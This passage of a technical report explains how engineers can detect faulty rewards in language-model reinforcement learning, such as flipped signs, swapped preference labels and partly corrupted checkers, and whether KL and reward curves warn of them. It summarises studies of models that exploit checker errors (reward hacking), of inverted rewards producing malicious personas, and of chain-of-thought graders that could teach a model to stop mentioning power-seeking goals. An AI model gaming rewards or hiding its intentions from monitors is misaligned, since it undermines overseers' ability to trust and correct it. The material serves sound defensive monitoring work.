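The first bug is the hardest to detect. The logging code and the trainer use the same wrong number, so the logged reward rises just as it would in a sound run. Normalising the scores on the reference policy's responses doesn't help, because the curve starts near zero with either sign. The 2019 bug probably had the effect described in the first two rows, but we don't know where the logging code read the score, so we can't say whether the reward curve rose or fell that night.

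If the sign is flipped after the reward is logged, the logged reward falls during training, and an engineer might blame an unstable run. The size of the fall helps to distinguish a flipped sign from instability. If scores under the starting policy are normally distributed with mean zero and unit variance, a policy's average score can't rise above √(2·KL) or fall below −√(2·KL). A policy that drifts in directions unrelated to the score stays near zero. At a KL of 8 nats the lower limit is −4, so if the logged reward is close to that and the text is still fluent, training is minimising the score efficiently.

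A flipped KL penalty is easier to spot if β is large enough to matter. At a β of 0.001, the reversed penalty adds only 0.01 to the objective at 10 nats, so for a long time the run would look like one with no penalty. A controller that adjusts β makes the problem worse. At the start the KL is below its target, so the controller lowers β, which weakens the push away from the reference. Once the KL passes the target, the controller raises β to reduce the KL, but each increase pushes the KL higher.

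Metrics already on the dashboard may be enough to detect this bug. The penalised reward minus the raw score should average −β·KL, which can't be positive. If the logged difference averages above zero over many samples, the penalty has the wrong sign, unless an error in the log-probabilities has made the measured KL negative.

Negating the advantages by mistake can have different effects in PPO and GRPO. In PPO, the reward already includes both the score and the KL penalty, so the error reverses both and the text should turn to gibberish. In GRPO, where the penalty is usually in the loss instead, the error reverses only the score. One wrong sign in a GRPO trainer can therefore produce the fluent, maximally bad policy that seems to have taken two sign changes in 2019.

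### Why the KL curve can't tell r from −r

Suppose the scores of the reference policy's responses to a prompt are symmetric around their average, so that a score 2 above average is as common as one 2 below. Training on r and training on −r then have the same reward–KL frontier, and both reach the same KL at any given β.

The proof uses the function from which the frontier was derived. Shift the scores so that their average is zero, which doesn't affect the optimal policy, and write t for 1/β. For the correct reward,

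Λ(t) = log E_ρ[e^{tr}]

For the inverted reward, the corresponding function is

Λ₋(t) = log E_ρ[e^{−tr}] = Λ(−t)

If r and −r have the same distribution under the reference, then Λ₋(t) = Λ(t) for every t. The optimal policy's mean reward is Λ′(t) and its KL is tΛ′(t) − Λ(t), so the two rewards give the same values of both. For example, with normal scores of unit variance and a β of 0.5, both runs end with a KL of 2 nats and a logged reward of 2. But the policy trained on r gives responses that average two standard deviations better than the reference's, while the policy trained on −r gives responses that average two standard deviations worse.

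The result compares optimal policies. Two real runs would differ somewhat, because a network may find some changes easier to learn than others, and because real scores are rarely quite symmetric. For small t, the KL at the optimum is approximately

KL ≈ σ²t²/2 + κt³/3

where σ² is the variance of the scores and κ is the average cubed deviation from their mean, which measures how lopsided they are. Inverting the reward changes only the sign of κ. With σ² = 1, κ = 0.5 and a β of 5, the KL is about 0.021 nats with the correct reward and 0.019 with the inverted one. Ordinary variation between random seeds would hide this difference. It grows as the policy moves further away, but by then an inverted reward has already done some damage.

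### When right answers are rarer than wrong ones

Pass/fail rewards can be far from symmetric. If the reference policy solves a problem 30% of the time, always solving it requires a KL divergence of at least 1.20 nats, as in the earlier example, while always failing requires only log(1/0.7), or 0.36 nats. The gap depends on how hard the problem is for the reference policy.

| Reference pass rate | Minimum KL, always right | Minimum KL, always wrong |
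|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.91 nats | 0.02 nats |
| 30% | 1.20 nats | 0.36 nats |
| 50% | 0.69 nats | 0.69 nats |
| 95% | 0.05 nats | 3.00 nats |

An inverted reward is cheap to satisfy on hard problems and expensive on easy ones. At a pass rate of 50%, the symmetry returns.

These minimums can expose an inverted reward only when the KL is too low for the logged pass rate. If the reference is known to solve 30% of the problems and the logged pass rate reaches 100% at a KL of 0.6 nats, the policy can't be solving them all, because that would require a higher KL. A KL of 1.5 nats wouldn't show whether the reward was inverted, because real policies use more KL than the minimum and an inverted run could easily reach 1.5 nats too.

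The first point on the reward curve is a better check. If a program tests for "not equal" where it should test for "equal", it gives wrong answers 1 and right answers 0, and the curve starts at 0.70 instead of 0.30. A batch of 256 answers has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so an engineer who has measured the reference's pass rate with separate code can see the error before the first update. Without that measurement, a start at 0.70 just suggests that the problems are easy. If the code instead multiplies the reward by −1, the curve starts at −0.30, which can't be a pass rate.

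### Reversed preference labels

The sign can also change before the policy's training begins, in the data for the reward model. Preference data usually comes as pairs, with one response marked as chosen and the other as rejected. If a script swaps the two columns, the reward model learns to score the worse response higher. The standard loss for a pair is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns the difference in scores into a probability. Swapping the labels has exactly the same effect on this loss as replacing r with −r. The best reward model for the swapped data is therefore the negative of the best one for the correct data, and it reaches the same loss. Nothing in the reward model's own training curve needs to look unusual.

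Accuracy on held-out pairs can reveal the swap, but only if their labels are correct. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites a reward-model accuracy of 66–71% on UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset with labels from GPT-4. A reward model trained on fully reversed labels should score 29–34% on correctly labelled pairs. Noisy labels pull accuracy towards 50% but not below it, so a result near 30% on a few hundred pairs points to a reversal. But most projects split one file into training and test sets. If the swap happened before the split, the reversed model scores 66–71% on the reversed test set and looks normal.

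It is easy to drop a minus sign from the loss itself. Ziegler and colleagues print their reward-model loss without one, although their trained models show that the code worked. Someone who minimised the formula as printed would train the reward model to make the labelers' choices as improbable as possible. The mistake would be visible in the loss values, because with four options the correct loss starts near 1.39 and can't go below zero, while the printed one starts near −1.39 and falls without limit.

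A standard benchmark should expose a complete reversal, but it can miss one confined to a single kind of judgment. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) took Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a strong open reward model trained on 26 million preference pairs, and trained it further on 1,000 pairs in which the harmful answer was marked as chosen. Each pair contained sound advice and plausible but harmful advice of similar length. They trained one version on medical questions and the other on financial ones.

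They then tested the models on 799 new pairs from eight areas of advice. They had a different language model write these pairs so that a quirk of style couldn't explain the results. They also scored the models on RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models.

| Reward model | Harmful advice scored higher | RewardBench 2, overall | RewardBench 2, safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 83.8 | 96.3 |
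| After reversed medical pairs | 87.6% | 78.5 | 85.3 |
| After reversed financial pairs | 97.6% | 79.0 | 89.8 |

Both altered models still beat the unaltered Skywork model built on Qwen3-8B, which scored 77.9 overall. Someone choosing by overall score would have picked an altered model, which prefers harmful advice, over a sound one. The safety score fell further but remained high, so it would be hard to recognise as a warning without the original model's score for comparison.

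A narrower spread of scores is a sign of narrow further training, not of reversed labels. In the original model, sound advice outscored harmful advice by 37 points on average. After training on reversed labels, harmful advice led by only about 3. Puri and Prakash also trained a control on 1,000 medical pairs in which both answers were sound and the more polite one was marked as chosen. Its average margin shrank to 3 points as well, still in favour of sound advice, and it scored the harmful answer higher in only 9.5% of pairs. Normalising the scores before reinforcement learning would hide the narrower spread anyway.

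### Runs with a deliberately inverted reward

OpenAI has since inverted rewards on purpose. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained the reasoning model o3-mini, and a version of it without safety training, on computer code and on advice about health, law and car maintenance, using 6,000 synthetic prompts per subject. Another model, o1, graded the responses. For each subject, one grading prompt rewarded accurate advice or secure code, and another rewarded inaccurate advice or vulnerable code. This resembles a score flipped before logging, since the inverted grade goes to both the trainer and the reward curve.

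In every run but one, the inverted rewards rose until they levelled off near their maximum. The exception was o3-mini trained to give bad health advice, which collapsed and never earned a high reward. Rewards in the runs with the correct graders also levelled off near their maximum, but sooner. An engineer looking at one of the successful inverted runs would have seen a slow but healthy reward curve.

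The difference in speed fits the pass/fail arithmetic. A capable model already gives mostly accurate advice. If 95% of its answers are accurate, becoming always accurate requires a KL divergence of at least 0.05 nats, while becoming always inaccurate requires at least 3 nats. An inverted reward should therefore take longer to learn and produce a higher KL. An engineer with a correct run for comparison could treat that as a warning, but slow learning and high KL also occur when the reward is correct and the task is hard.

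The models' text showed the problem more clearly than the reward did. Wang and colleagues asked the trained models unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and measured how often the answers were malicious or unethical. Both original models had scored 0%, and many of the runs with inverted rewards scored well above that. The effect was stronger in the model without safety training. Later checkpoints also became less coherent, so the researchers used the last one that stayed under a set limit on incoherent responses. In their written reasoning, models rewarded for bad answers mentioned playing characters such as "AntiGPT" much more often than those rewarded for good answers.

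An inverted reward can also produce a flat curve. Puri and Prakash mention an experiment by Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), who used GRPO with a language-model grader to make open models misaligned and first had to overcome a "cold-start problem" with a short warm-up. This was probably because GRPO computes advantages from differences in reward within a group. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries and the group size is 16, only 1.6% of groups contain one. In the other groups, all the rewards are identical, so they provide no learning signal. The correct reward would produce just as few useful groups, but its curve would start near the maximum instead of the minimum.

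An optimiser given a reversed reward can actively favour harmful choices, rather than just fail to learn. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026) describes a system in which a generator writes programs to train a small model and earns a reward based on how useful each program seems to be for learning. When the researchers negated this reward, the small model ended up worse than one with random weights. The setting is far from RLHF, and the result describes the finished model, not a training curve.

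The nearest experiment to a reversed KL penalty is in *Rebellious Student*, which gives extra weight to tokens that a teacher model considers unlikely, but only in responses with correct answers. When the researchers applied the same weighting to every response, the run at first matched the normal one. Then response length and entropy grew without limit, and training collapsed around step 40. The analogy is loose because the teacher isn't a reference policy and the weighting isn't a KL penalty, but the normal start followed by runaway growth matches the prediction for a penalty with the wrong sign.

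### Checking the sign directly

A more reliable method is to give the trainer pairs of responses in which one is plainly better, and see whether the policy moves toward the better response or the worse one. A pair could be a right and a wrong answer to the same sum, or a polite reply and an abusive one.

1. Choose one prompt with a better response a and a worse response b, of about the same length.
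2. Record D = log π(a|x) − log π(b|x), the policy's log-probability for the better response minus that for the worse one.
3. Insert both responses where the policy's own samples would normally enter, and let the production code score them, normalise the scores, apply the penalty and compute the advantages.
4. Make one small update to a copy of the policy, with a fresh optimiser, and compute D again.

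If the signs are right, D rises. When the advantages are +1 for a and −1 for b, as in a GRPO group of two, the update follows the gradient of D, so a small step of size η raises D by about η‖∇D‖². A reversed sign anywhere in the chain lowers D by the same amount. The KL penalty doesn't interfere if the copy starts as the reference policy, because the log-ratio of every token is then zero.

The precautions in the steps have practical reasons. Many trainers average the loss over each response's tokens, so a large difference in length can distort the comparison. An optimiser that carries momentum from earlier updates may keep moving the policy in the old direction, whichever response the new pair marks as preferred. Someone also has to write or check the pairs by hand, because if they come from the same file as the training data, a script that swapped the labels there has probably swapped theirs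 too.

Scoring the pairs with the reward model alone is quicker and catches reversed labels, but it misses any flip introduced later, in the reward shaping, the advantages or the loss. Checking the update covers all of these stages. Sign errors at two stages can cancel, leaving the update correct while the logged score is inverted, so the score of each response is worth recording as well.

One pair isn't enough, because a sound reward model sometimes gets a pair wrong. If it ranks 70% of ordinary pairs correctly, it has a 5% chance of getting half or fewer of 20 pairs right. With 50 pairs, the chance is about 0.2%. Fewer pairs are needed when the better answer is obvious. The pairs should still cover every kind of judgment that matters, since the altered Skywork models would have passed a test that contained only mathematics.

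The sign of the KL penalty needs a separate test. An engineer can take a checkpoint that has already moved away from the reference, give every response the same reward and train for a short time. The KL should fall, and if it rises, the penalty has the wrong sign. The test doesn't work from the reference policy, because the KL is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero.

The 2019 project ran known-answer checks on its human labelers but not on its trainer. Scale AI, which supplied the labelers, mixed questions with agreed answers into their work and removed labelers who did badly. An equivalent check on the trainer takes a few minutes of computing. An engineer can set it to run automatically after every code change, and a refactor in particular should trigger it.

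Another of the project's measurements could have been used to stop the faulty run automatically. In online runs, Ziegler and colleagues regularly showed labelers two continuations from the current policy and two from the reference, and recorded how often one from the policy won. A policy as good as the reference would win half the time. Labelers had instructions never to choose explicit text, so a policy that wrote nothing else would have lost almost every comparison. If the faulty run collected these labels, a rule that halts training when the policy wins fewer than 35 of its last 100 comparisons would have stopped it while the researchers slept. A policy as good as the reference would win that few in about one of every 1,000 sets of 100 comparisons.

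## Would a partly corrupted reward show up?

An inverted reward is wrong for every response, but other faults affect only a few. They can change the policy's behaviour while barely moving either curve. Suppose the reference policy shows some unwanted behaviour in 0.1% of its responses and training raises this to 2%. If nothing else changes, the sequence KL is

0.02 log(0.02/0.001) + 0.98 log(0.98/0.999) = 0.041 nats

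That is about 0.00008 nats per token in a 500-token response, and no engineer would notice it on a KL curve that has reached 8 nats. The same formula gives the minimum KL for other changes in how often a behaviour occurs:

| Share of responses before | Share after | KL in nats | Per token, over 500 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 0.001 | 0.000002 |
| 0.1% | 2% | 0.041 | 0.00008 |
| 65% | 90% | 0.17 | 0.0003 |
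| 30% | 90% | 0.79 | 0.0016 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 6.9 | 0.014 |

The reward curve is no more sensitive. If the fault adds one standard deviation to the score of 2% of responses, the average score rises by 0.02 standard deviations. The standard error of an average over n responses is 1/√n standard deviations, so it takes about 22,500 responses for this shift to reach three standard errors. At 512 responses per batch, that is 44 batches, and ordinary learning will usually move the average much further in that time. The shift is also upward, which is the direction engineers expect.

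Counting the behaviour directly is a far easier way to detect the change, but someone has to know which behaviour to count. Among 500 responses, an engineer would expect 10 cases at the new rate and 0.5 at the old one. At the old rate, fewer than one in 5,000 such samples would contain five or more cases.

The behaviour may not stay at 2%. The optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of a behaviour by e^(b/β), where b is the extra reward and β is the KL coefficient. With b = 1 and a starting rate of 0.1%, a β of 0.33 gives a final rate of 2%, but a β of 0.1 gives 96%. A rate of 2% therefore more likely means that the problem is at an early stage or that the fault applies only to certain prompts.

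### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that affected only certain prompts. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI looked into its verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but this didn't seem alarming at the time.

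The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation linked it to "Nerdy", an optional personality whose instructions asked for playful language. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as other responses.

OpenAI contrasts the rise in goblin mentions with bugs that show up as "a tanking eval or a spiking training metric". It doesn't say which metrics it checked or what the KL and reward curves looked like. The KL probably wouldn't have helped much, because if one response in 1,000 had mentioned goblins before, a rise of 175% would have added only about 0.001 nats to it.

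OpenAI found the cause by having Codex, its coding agent, compare outputs from reinforcement learning. Codex compared the rewards for outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with those for other outputs from the same task. One reward signal, meant to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out. It scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets or the size of the difference. If there were 21 datasets, for example, 76.2% would be 16 of them, and chance alone would produce 16 or more about 1.3% of the time. The comparison also can't show whether the word itself raised the score, because outputs with goblins may have been more playful in other ways, which the reward was supposed to favour. Replacing the goblin with something duller and scoring the same output again would test this, but OpenAI doesn't report doing so.

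The reward applied only to prompts with the Nerdy instructions, but mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion on prompts without them. OpenAI's explanation is that the style transferred, and that later training could reinforce it by reusing the model's outputs as examples. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. If the reference policy for the next run has already learned the habit from such data, the KL starts at zero and the curve may not show the habit at all.

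OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, so Codex needed an instruction to suppress mentions of the creatures.

### Graders that saw the chain of thought

A reward can also be wrong because the scoring code receives the wrong input. Reasoning models write a chain of thought before they answer, and developers read it for signs of misbehaviour. Developers generally try not to reward or penalise its content, because a model that loses reward for admitting bad intentions may learn to leave them out. Anthropic and OpenAI have both accidentally let this content affect the reward.

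Anthropic made an error while training Claude Mythos Preview that exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function, according to *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research. The same error had already affected the earlier models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training.

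Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the leak to several misconfigurations in the software behind the company's training environments (the tasks and scoring code that the model trains on). It doesn't say what first revealed the problem. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to these environments for about a month and rebuilt the software.

OpenAI found its own cases by scanning past training runs with a new automated system. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models among those affected. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that the grader at fault, a language model, scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's trajectories.

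Neither Anthropic's post nor Redwood's account of OpenAI's evidence describes the KL or reward curves. The curves may well have looked normal, because a grader given some extra text still returns plausible scores, and the policy can still raise them.

OpenAI concluded that the damage was probably small because access to the chain of thought had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores, and a measure of how well monitors can detect misbehaviour from the chain of thought stayed fairly constant. Redwood considered this moderately strong evidence but described how it could mislead. If the policy mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those, the policy could learn over training to stop mentioning those goals.

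This scenario involves 1.5% × 0.1% of all trajectories, or 15 per million. (The review's figure is ten times too high because of an arithmetic error.) If each of these lost one standard deviation of reward, the average would fall by 0.000015 standard deviations, and detecting that at three standard errors would take 40 billion trajectories. Dropping a remark that appears in 0.1% of responses adds about 0.001 nats of KL divergence. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they think the scenario is unlikely, though they couldn't share their reasons.

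Two simple checks examine the reward function's input. Redwood suggests reading 100 random samples of exactly what the reward function receives. If 8% of samples are affected, the chance that none appear among the 100 is about 0.02%. That chance rises to 22% if 1.5% are affected, and to 99% if 0.01% are. The other check is to change only the chain of thought, run the reward function again and see whether the score changes. A program can repeat this on any number of trajectories. If the grader's scores vary from one call to the next, the engineer has to compare the change with that variation.

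### Random errors in a pass/fail reward

A model can still learn when much more of its reward is corrupted than in these cases. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of faulty automatic rewards and found that the kind of error matters more than its rate.

Suppose a checker passes a fraction f₊ of wrong answers and fails a fraction f₋ of right ones, at random. If the policy's true accuracy is a, the logged pass rate is

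f₊ + (1 − f₊ − f₋) a

GRPO subtracts the average reward of each group, which removes the first term. The remaining signal is the correct one multiplied by J = 1 − f₊ − f₋. If J is positive, the policy should learn in the right direction, but more slowly. If J is zero, there is no signal to learn from, and if J is negative, the signal acts like an inverted reward.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics using PPO without a KL penalty. For a random share of questions, they reversed the rewards of all the responses. When they did this for 40% of questions, accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose from about 5% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% with correct rewards. Training collapsed when they reversed the rewards for 50% of questions.

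At 40%, J is 0.2. If the training problems were about as hard as the test, the logged reward would have risen only from 0.41 to 0.54 while true accuracy rose from 5% to 72%. An engineer might think the run was learning very little. As with an inverted checker, the starting reward would be the better clue, because 0.41 is too high for a policy that solves 5% of problems.

Not every model tolerates so much noise. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed for 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. The distribution of errors also matters. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected that errors in individual responses would only slow learning. A later study in the review found that reversing the rewards of 10% of individual responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points, while reversing up to 15% of whole groups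 lowered it by no more than about 2.

This may be because of how GRPO calculates advantages. If all 16 responses to a question are wrong, reversing the rewards for the whole group leaves them identical, so the group still has no effect on training. If the checker wrongly passes just one of the 16, that wrong answer gets an advantage of 3.9, and training strongly reinforces it.

Errors in a reward model also seem to do limited harm, up to a point. Lv and colleagues trained policies for open-ended questions with reward models of different accuracy. A policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model beat one trained with a 75%-accurate model by a net 4% of comparisons, but the results were clearly worse at 65% accuracy.

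### Wrong labels can produce a better reward curve

Reward errors that match the model's own mistakes are harder to spot than random ones. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B for matching wrong answers that a Qwen model had produced. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 24.1 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct labels.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked these labels and found that 16.4% were actually correct. Some problems had several valid answers, and for others the checking software had failed to match the same answer written in a different format. After the correct labels were removed, training on the wrong ones left accuracy on MATH-500 about 9 points lower than training on clean data. Rewarding any answer in the right format, correct or not, gave roughly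 the same accuracy as training on the wrong labels.

The average reward during training, however, was 149% higher with the wrong labels than with clean data, so an engineer comparing the two reward curves would have preferred the faulty run. Zhu and Kang attribute the higher reward to the model exploiting flawed habits it already had. The wrong labels were answers the model was inclined to give, so it could match them easily.

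Human errors in the training data also lower accuracy. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected the 372 that had mistakes. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected version.

### How can accuracy rise on random rewards?

Shao and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a random reward, giving each response 1 or 0 with equal probability whatever its content. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%. In such a run, the reward curve stays near 0.5 because the policy can't change the odds, so the fault is visible in the reward curve but not in the accuracy test.

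Their explanation is that training strengthened Qwen2.5-Math's existing habit of reasoning by writing Python code, which it can't run. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. During training on uninformative rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to over 90%. Shao and colleagues attribute this increase to GRPO's clipping rule, which can amplify what the model already does often.

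Writing code more often can't explain the whole gain. If answers with and without code had each kept their original accuracy, raising the share with code to 90% would have lifted overall accuracy only to 57.6%, a gain of about 8 of the 21.4 points. That change alone could produce a KL divergence of as little as 0.17 nats, so even a large change in accuracy needn't involve much KL.

The result depends heavily on the model and the benchmark. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained nothing from random rewards or got worse. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition held after all the models' training data cutoffs, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points.

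One explanation is that Qwen had seen the test. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues for contamination and adds that the starting accuracy was probably too low, because the prompt format didn't suit the base model. Some of the apparent gain would then come from learning the format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also compared the scores in *Spurious Rewards* with official and standardised ones and found a discrepancy.

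Contamination probably doesn't fully explain the gains from random rewards. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found such gains in Llama and QwQ models as well. They also calculated that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful learning signal. In their account, random rewards do less harm to a stronger model because it produces fewer wrong answers that could earn a reward by luck.

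Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, tested that account on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. They trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2, one from the end of pretraining and one from slightly later, on the same responses with the same random rewards. When the responses came from the later checkpoint, that checkpoint gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one gained 2.9. The difference must come from the checkpoints, since both received rewards for the same wrong answers.

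A single run on random rewards is unreliable evidence. When both checkpoints trained on the earlier one's responses, the later checkpoint's best run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but its average gain over 16 runs was only 4.5 points. A developer who saw only the best run could easily conclude that the reward was working. Gupta and Joshi recommend training a comparison model on random rewards and testing more than one model family. The second precaution is rare in the studies they reviewed, where 44 of the 46 that trained a policy used a Qwen model.

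### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Random errors occur at the same rate whatever the policy writes. Other errors depend on the content of the response, and training can make these more common. Egashira, Vero and colleagues demonstrated this in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) with sums of decimal numbers. Their checker was correct except that it also passed any response containing a chosen word.

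Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the word was "Certainly" and ended at 0.6% when it was "python", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The model put "Certainly" at the start of otherwise normal reasoning, but with "python" it learned to write imitation Python code followed by an invented result. The effects were so different because the model learned a whole style of answer with each word, and only the "python" style interfered with the arithmetic.

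Egashira and colleagues found that such a collapse can happen even when the checker passes very few wrong answers at the start. A checker's error rate before training is therefore a poor predictor of how the policy will respond to those errors. When the word passed the checker only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it.

The curves would look healthy during the collapse. The checker's reward rises towards its maximum, as it does when a model learns to solve the problems. The KL doesn't distinguish the two cases either. If 1% of the initial responses contain the word, a policy that always includes it has a KL of at least 4.6 nats. The same minimum applies to a policy that goes from solving 1% of problems to solving all of them.

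Some content-dependent errors never become common, because the policy doesn't find a reliable way to cause them. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, incomplete unit tests let some wrong programs pass. These false passes inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems hardly changed. The logged reward in that run overstated the policy's skill but didn't misdirect its training.

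### A distance without a direction

Raising the share of responses that mention goblins from 0.1% to 2% adds 0.041 nats of KL, and so does the same increase in responses that insult the user. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) object to KL as a monitor mainly because it treats all deviations from the reference policy alike. They add that a policy can exploit an improbable feature, such as a sycophantic tone, with little effect on the overall KL.

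A behaviour that is improbable under the reference policy adds little to the KL divergence only while it stays fairly rare. Making it universal adds 6.9 nats if it starts at 0.1%. Increased flattery can also add little, because flattery is already common. If the reference policy flatters in 30% of its responses, flattering in 90% adds only 0.79 nats. The KL is therefore likely to miss both rare faults and exaggerations of ordinary habits. It is more likely to reveal behaviour that was rare at first and then became widespread.

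### Some advantages have the wrong sign

A partly corrupted reward can also push training the wrong way on responses it scored correctly. Suppose four responses to a prompt deserve rewards of 0, 1, 2 and 3. Their mean is 1.5, so training discourages the first two and encourages the last two. If a fault adds 8 to the first reward, the mean becomes 3.5, and training encourages the worst response and discourages the other three. Three of the four advantages now have the wrong sign, although only one reward was wrong. The logged average reward has also more than doubled.

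Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens in ordinary training with an imperfect reward model (the proxy). They trained a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarise posts and used a larger reward model as the gold reward. The share of responses whose advantage had the wrong sign grew during training. At high KL, the proxy's accuracy on the policy's own responses fell towards 50%, which is chance level. The proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward collapsed.

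Their remedy gives less weight to responses whose sign is fragile. Most reward models compute the score from a list of numbers, or features, that describe the response, using one weight for each feature. Write A for a response's advantage, h for its features and h̄ for the group's average features. The smallest change to the weights that would reverse the sign of A has size

Δ = |A| / ‖h − h̄‖

Training then reduces the influence of responses with a small Δ, and reverses it for the smallest. In the Pythia experiment, the gold model scored the resulting summaries higher than human-written ones 60.0% of the time, compared with 21.0% for ordinary training. The method did not improve results for a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (66.0% against 66.9%). With a KL coefficient of only 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both methods.

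Δ could also serve as a warning, since it needs no gold reward. Signs with a larger Δ agreed with the gold model more often. But Δ measures only how easily the sign would flip, so it can be large when the reward model is confidently wrong. Reversing the whole reward doesn't change Δ, because |A| and the features stay the same. Δ also might not reveal a stray bonus that other code adds after the reward model computes its score.

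### Splitting the curves

Averages hide partial faults because unaffected responses dilute them. To make these faults easier to see, an engineer can log each component of the reward separately and plot reward and KL divergence for each type of prompt.

Suppose a stray bonus of one standard deviation has spread from 0.1% to 2% of responses. Detecting this increase from the total reward alone takes about 22,500 responses. If the bonus is plotted separately, about 500 are enough, because the noise in the other components no longer matters.

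Splitting KL and reward by prompt type helps most when the fault is confined to one type. Suppose 2% of prompts are affected, and a behaviour goes from 0.1% to 100% of the responses to them. The average KL rises by only 0.14 nats, which is easy to miss, but the KL on the affected prompts rises by 6.9 nats. If the behaviour also earns one standard deviation of extra reward, nine responses to the affected prompts are enough to detect it at three standard errors. Collecting those nine would take about 450 responses overall. The split doesn't help when a fault is spread evenly over all prompts, because every group then shows the same small shift and has fewer responses to average.

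The goblin case shows the limits of both splits. The Nerdy reward was supposed to rise, so its curve alone would not have raised suspicion. A separate curve for Nerdy prompts might have shown a higher KL, but OpenAI wanted the model to write differently there. A finer comparison revealed the cause by comparing one reward component's scores for outputs on the same task with and without a particular word, which required people to have noticed the word first.

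Results on test problems also need to be listed by problem. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models generated their own rewards. Accuracy stayed flat or rose, but the models lost the ability to solve 21.6% of the problems and gained it for only 0.7%. A list of results by problem would have exposed this immediately.

Finer curves produce more false alarms. Five reward components for each of 50 prompt types make 250 curves, and an engineer who checks each curve 100 times during a run makes 25,000 checks. An alarm set at three standard errors goes off by chance in 0.27% of checks, so a run with nothing wrong would produce about 68 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 4.1 standard errors reduces this to about one, but increases the number of responses needed in the example from nine to 17.

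Checking an alarm takes staff time, which may be scarcer than data. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to decide what to do about each environment the automated monitors flagged, and problems arrived faster than staff could deal with them. In some cases reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so the flawed environments stayed in training longer. When the company reviewed its environments during the April freeze, it flagged over 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration.

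A second test on fresh responses can filter out most chance alarms before anyone has to investigate them. If each of the 68 chance alarms must recur at the same threshold to count, only about 0.2 per run should remain. Alarms from real but harmless changes will also recur, so someone still has to read the responses to tell those changes from faults.

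## How reliably have these curves given warning?

Judging how reliably reward and KL curves warn of trouble requires data from both failed and successful runs. Failed runs show how often the curves warn in time, and successful runs show how often they give false alarms. The published evidence comes mostly from failed runs, often one at a time.

### A test on an image generator

The most direct test comes from text-to-image generation. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tuned an image generator against four reward models at once. CLIP and ICT score how well a picture matches its prompt, while HPS and HP predict which pictures people will prefer. Human experts judged that reward hacking began at step 200 and that HPS caused it. The typical signs of reward hacking are garish colours, distorted sharpness and vertical stripes.

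Ba and colleagues then checked whether simple statistics would have revealed the problem. Every 100 steps, they generated 50 pictures from the same prompt and computed the mean, the standard deviation and a KL divergence for each reward.

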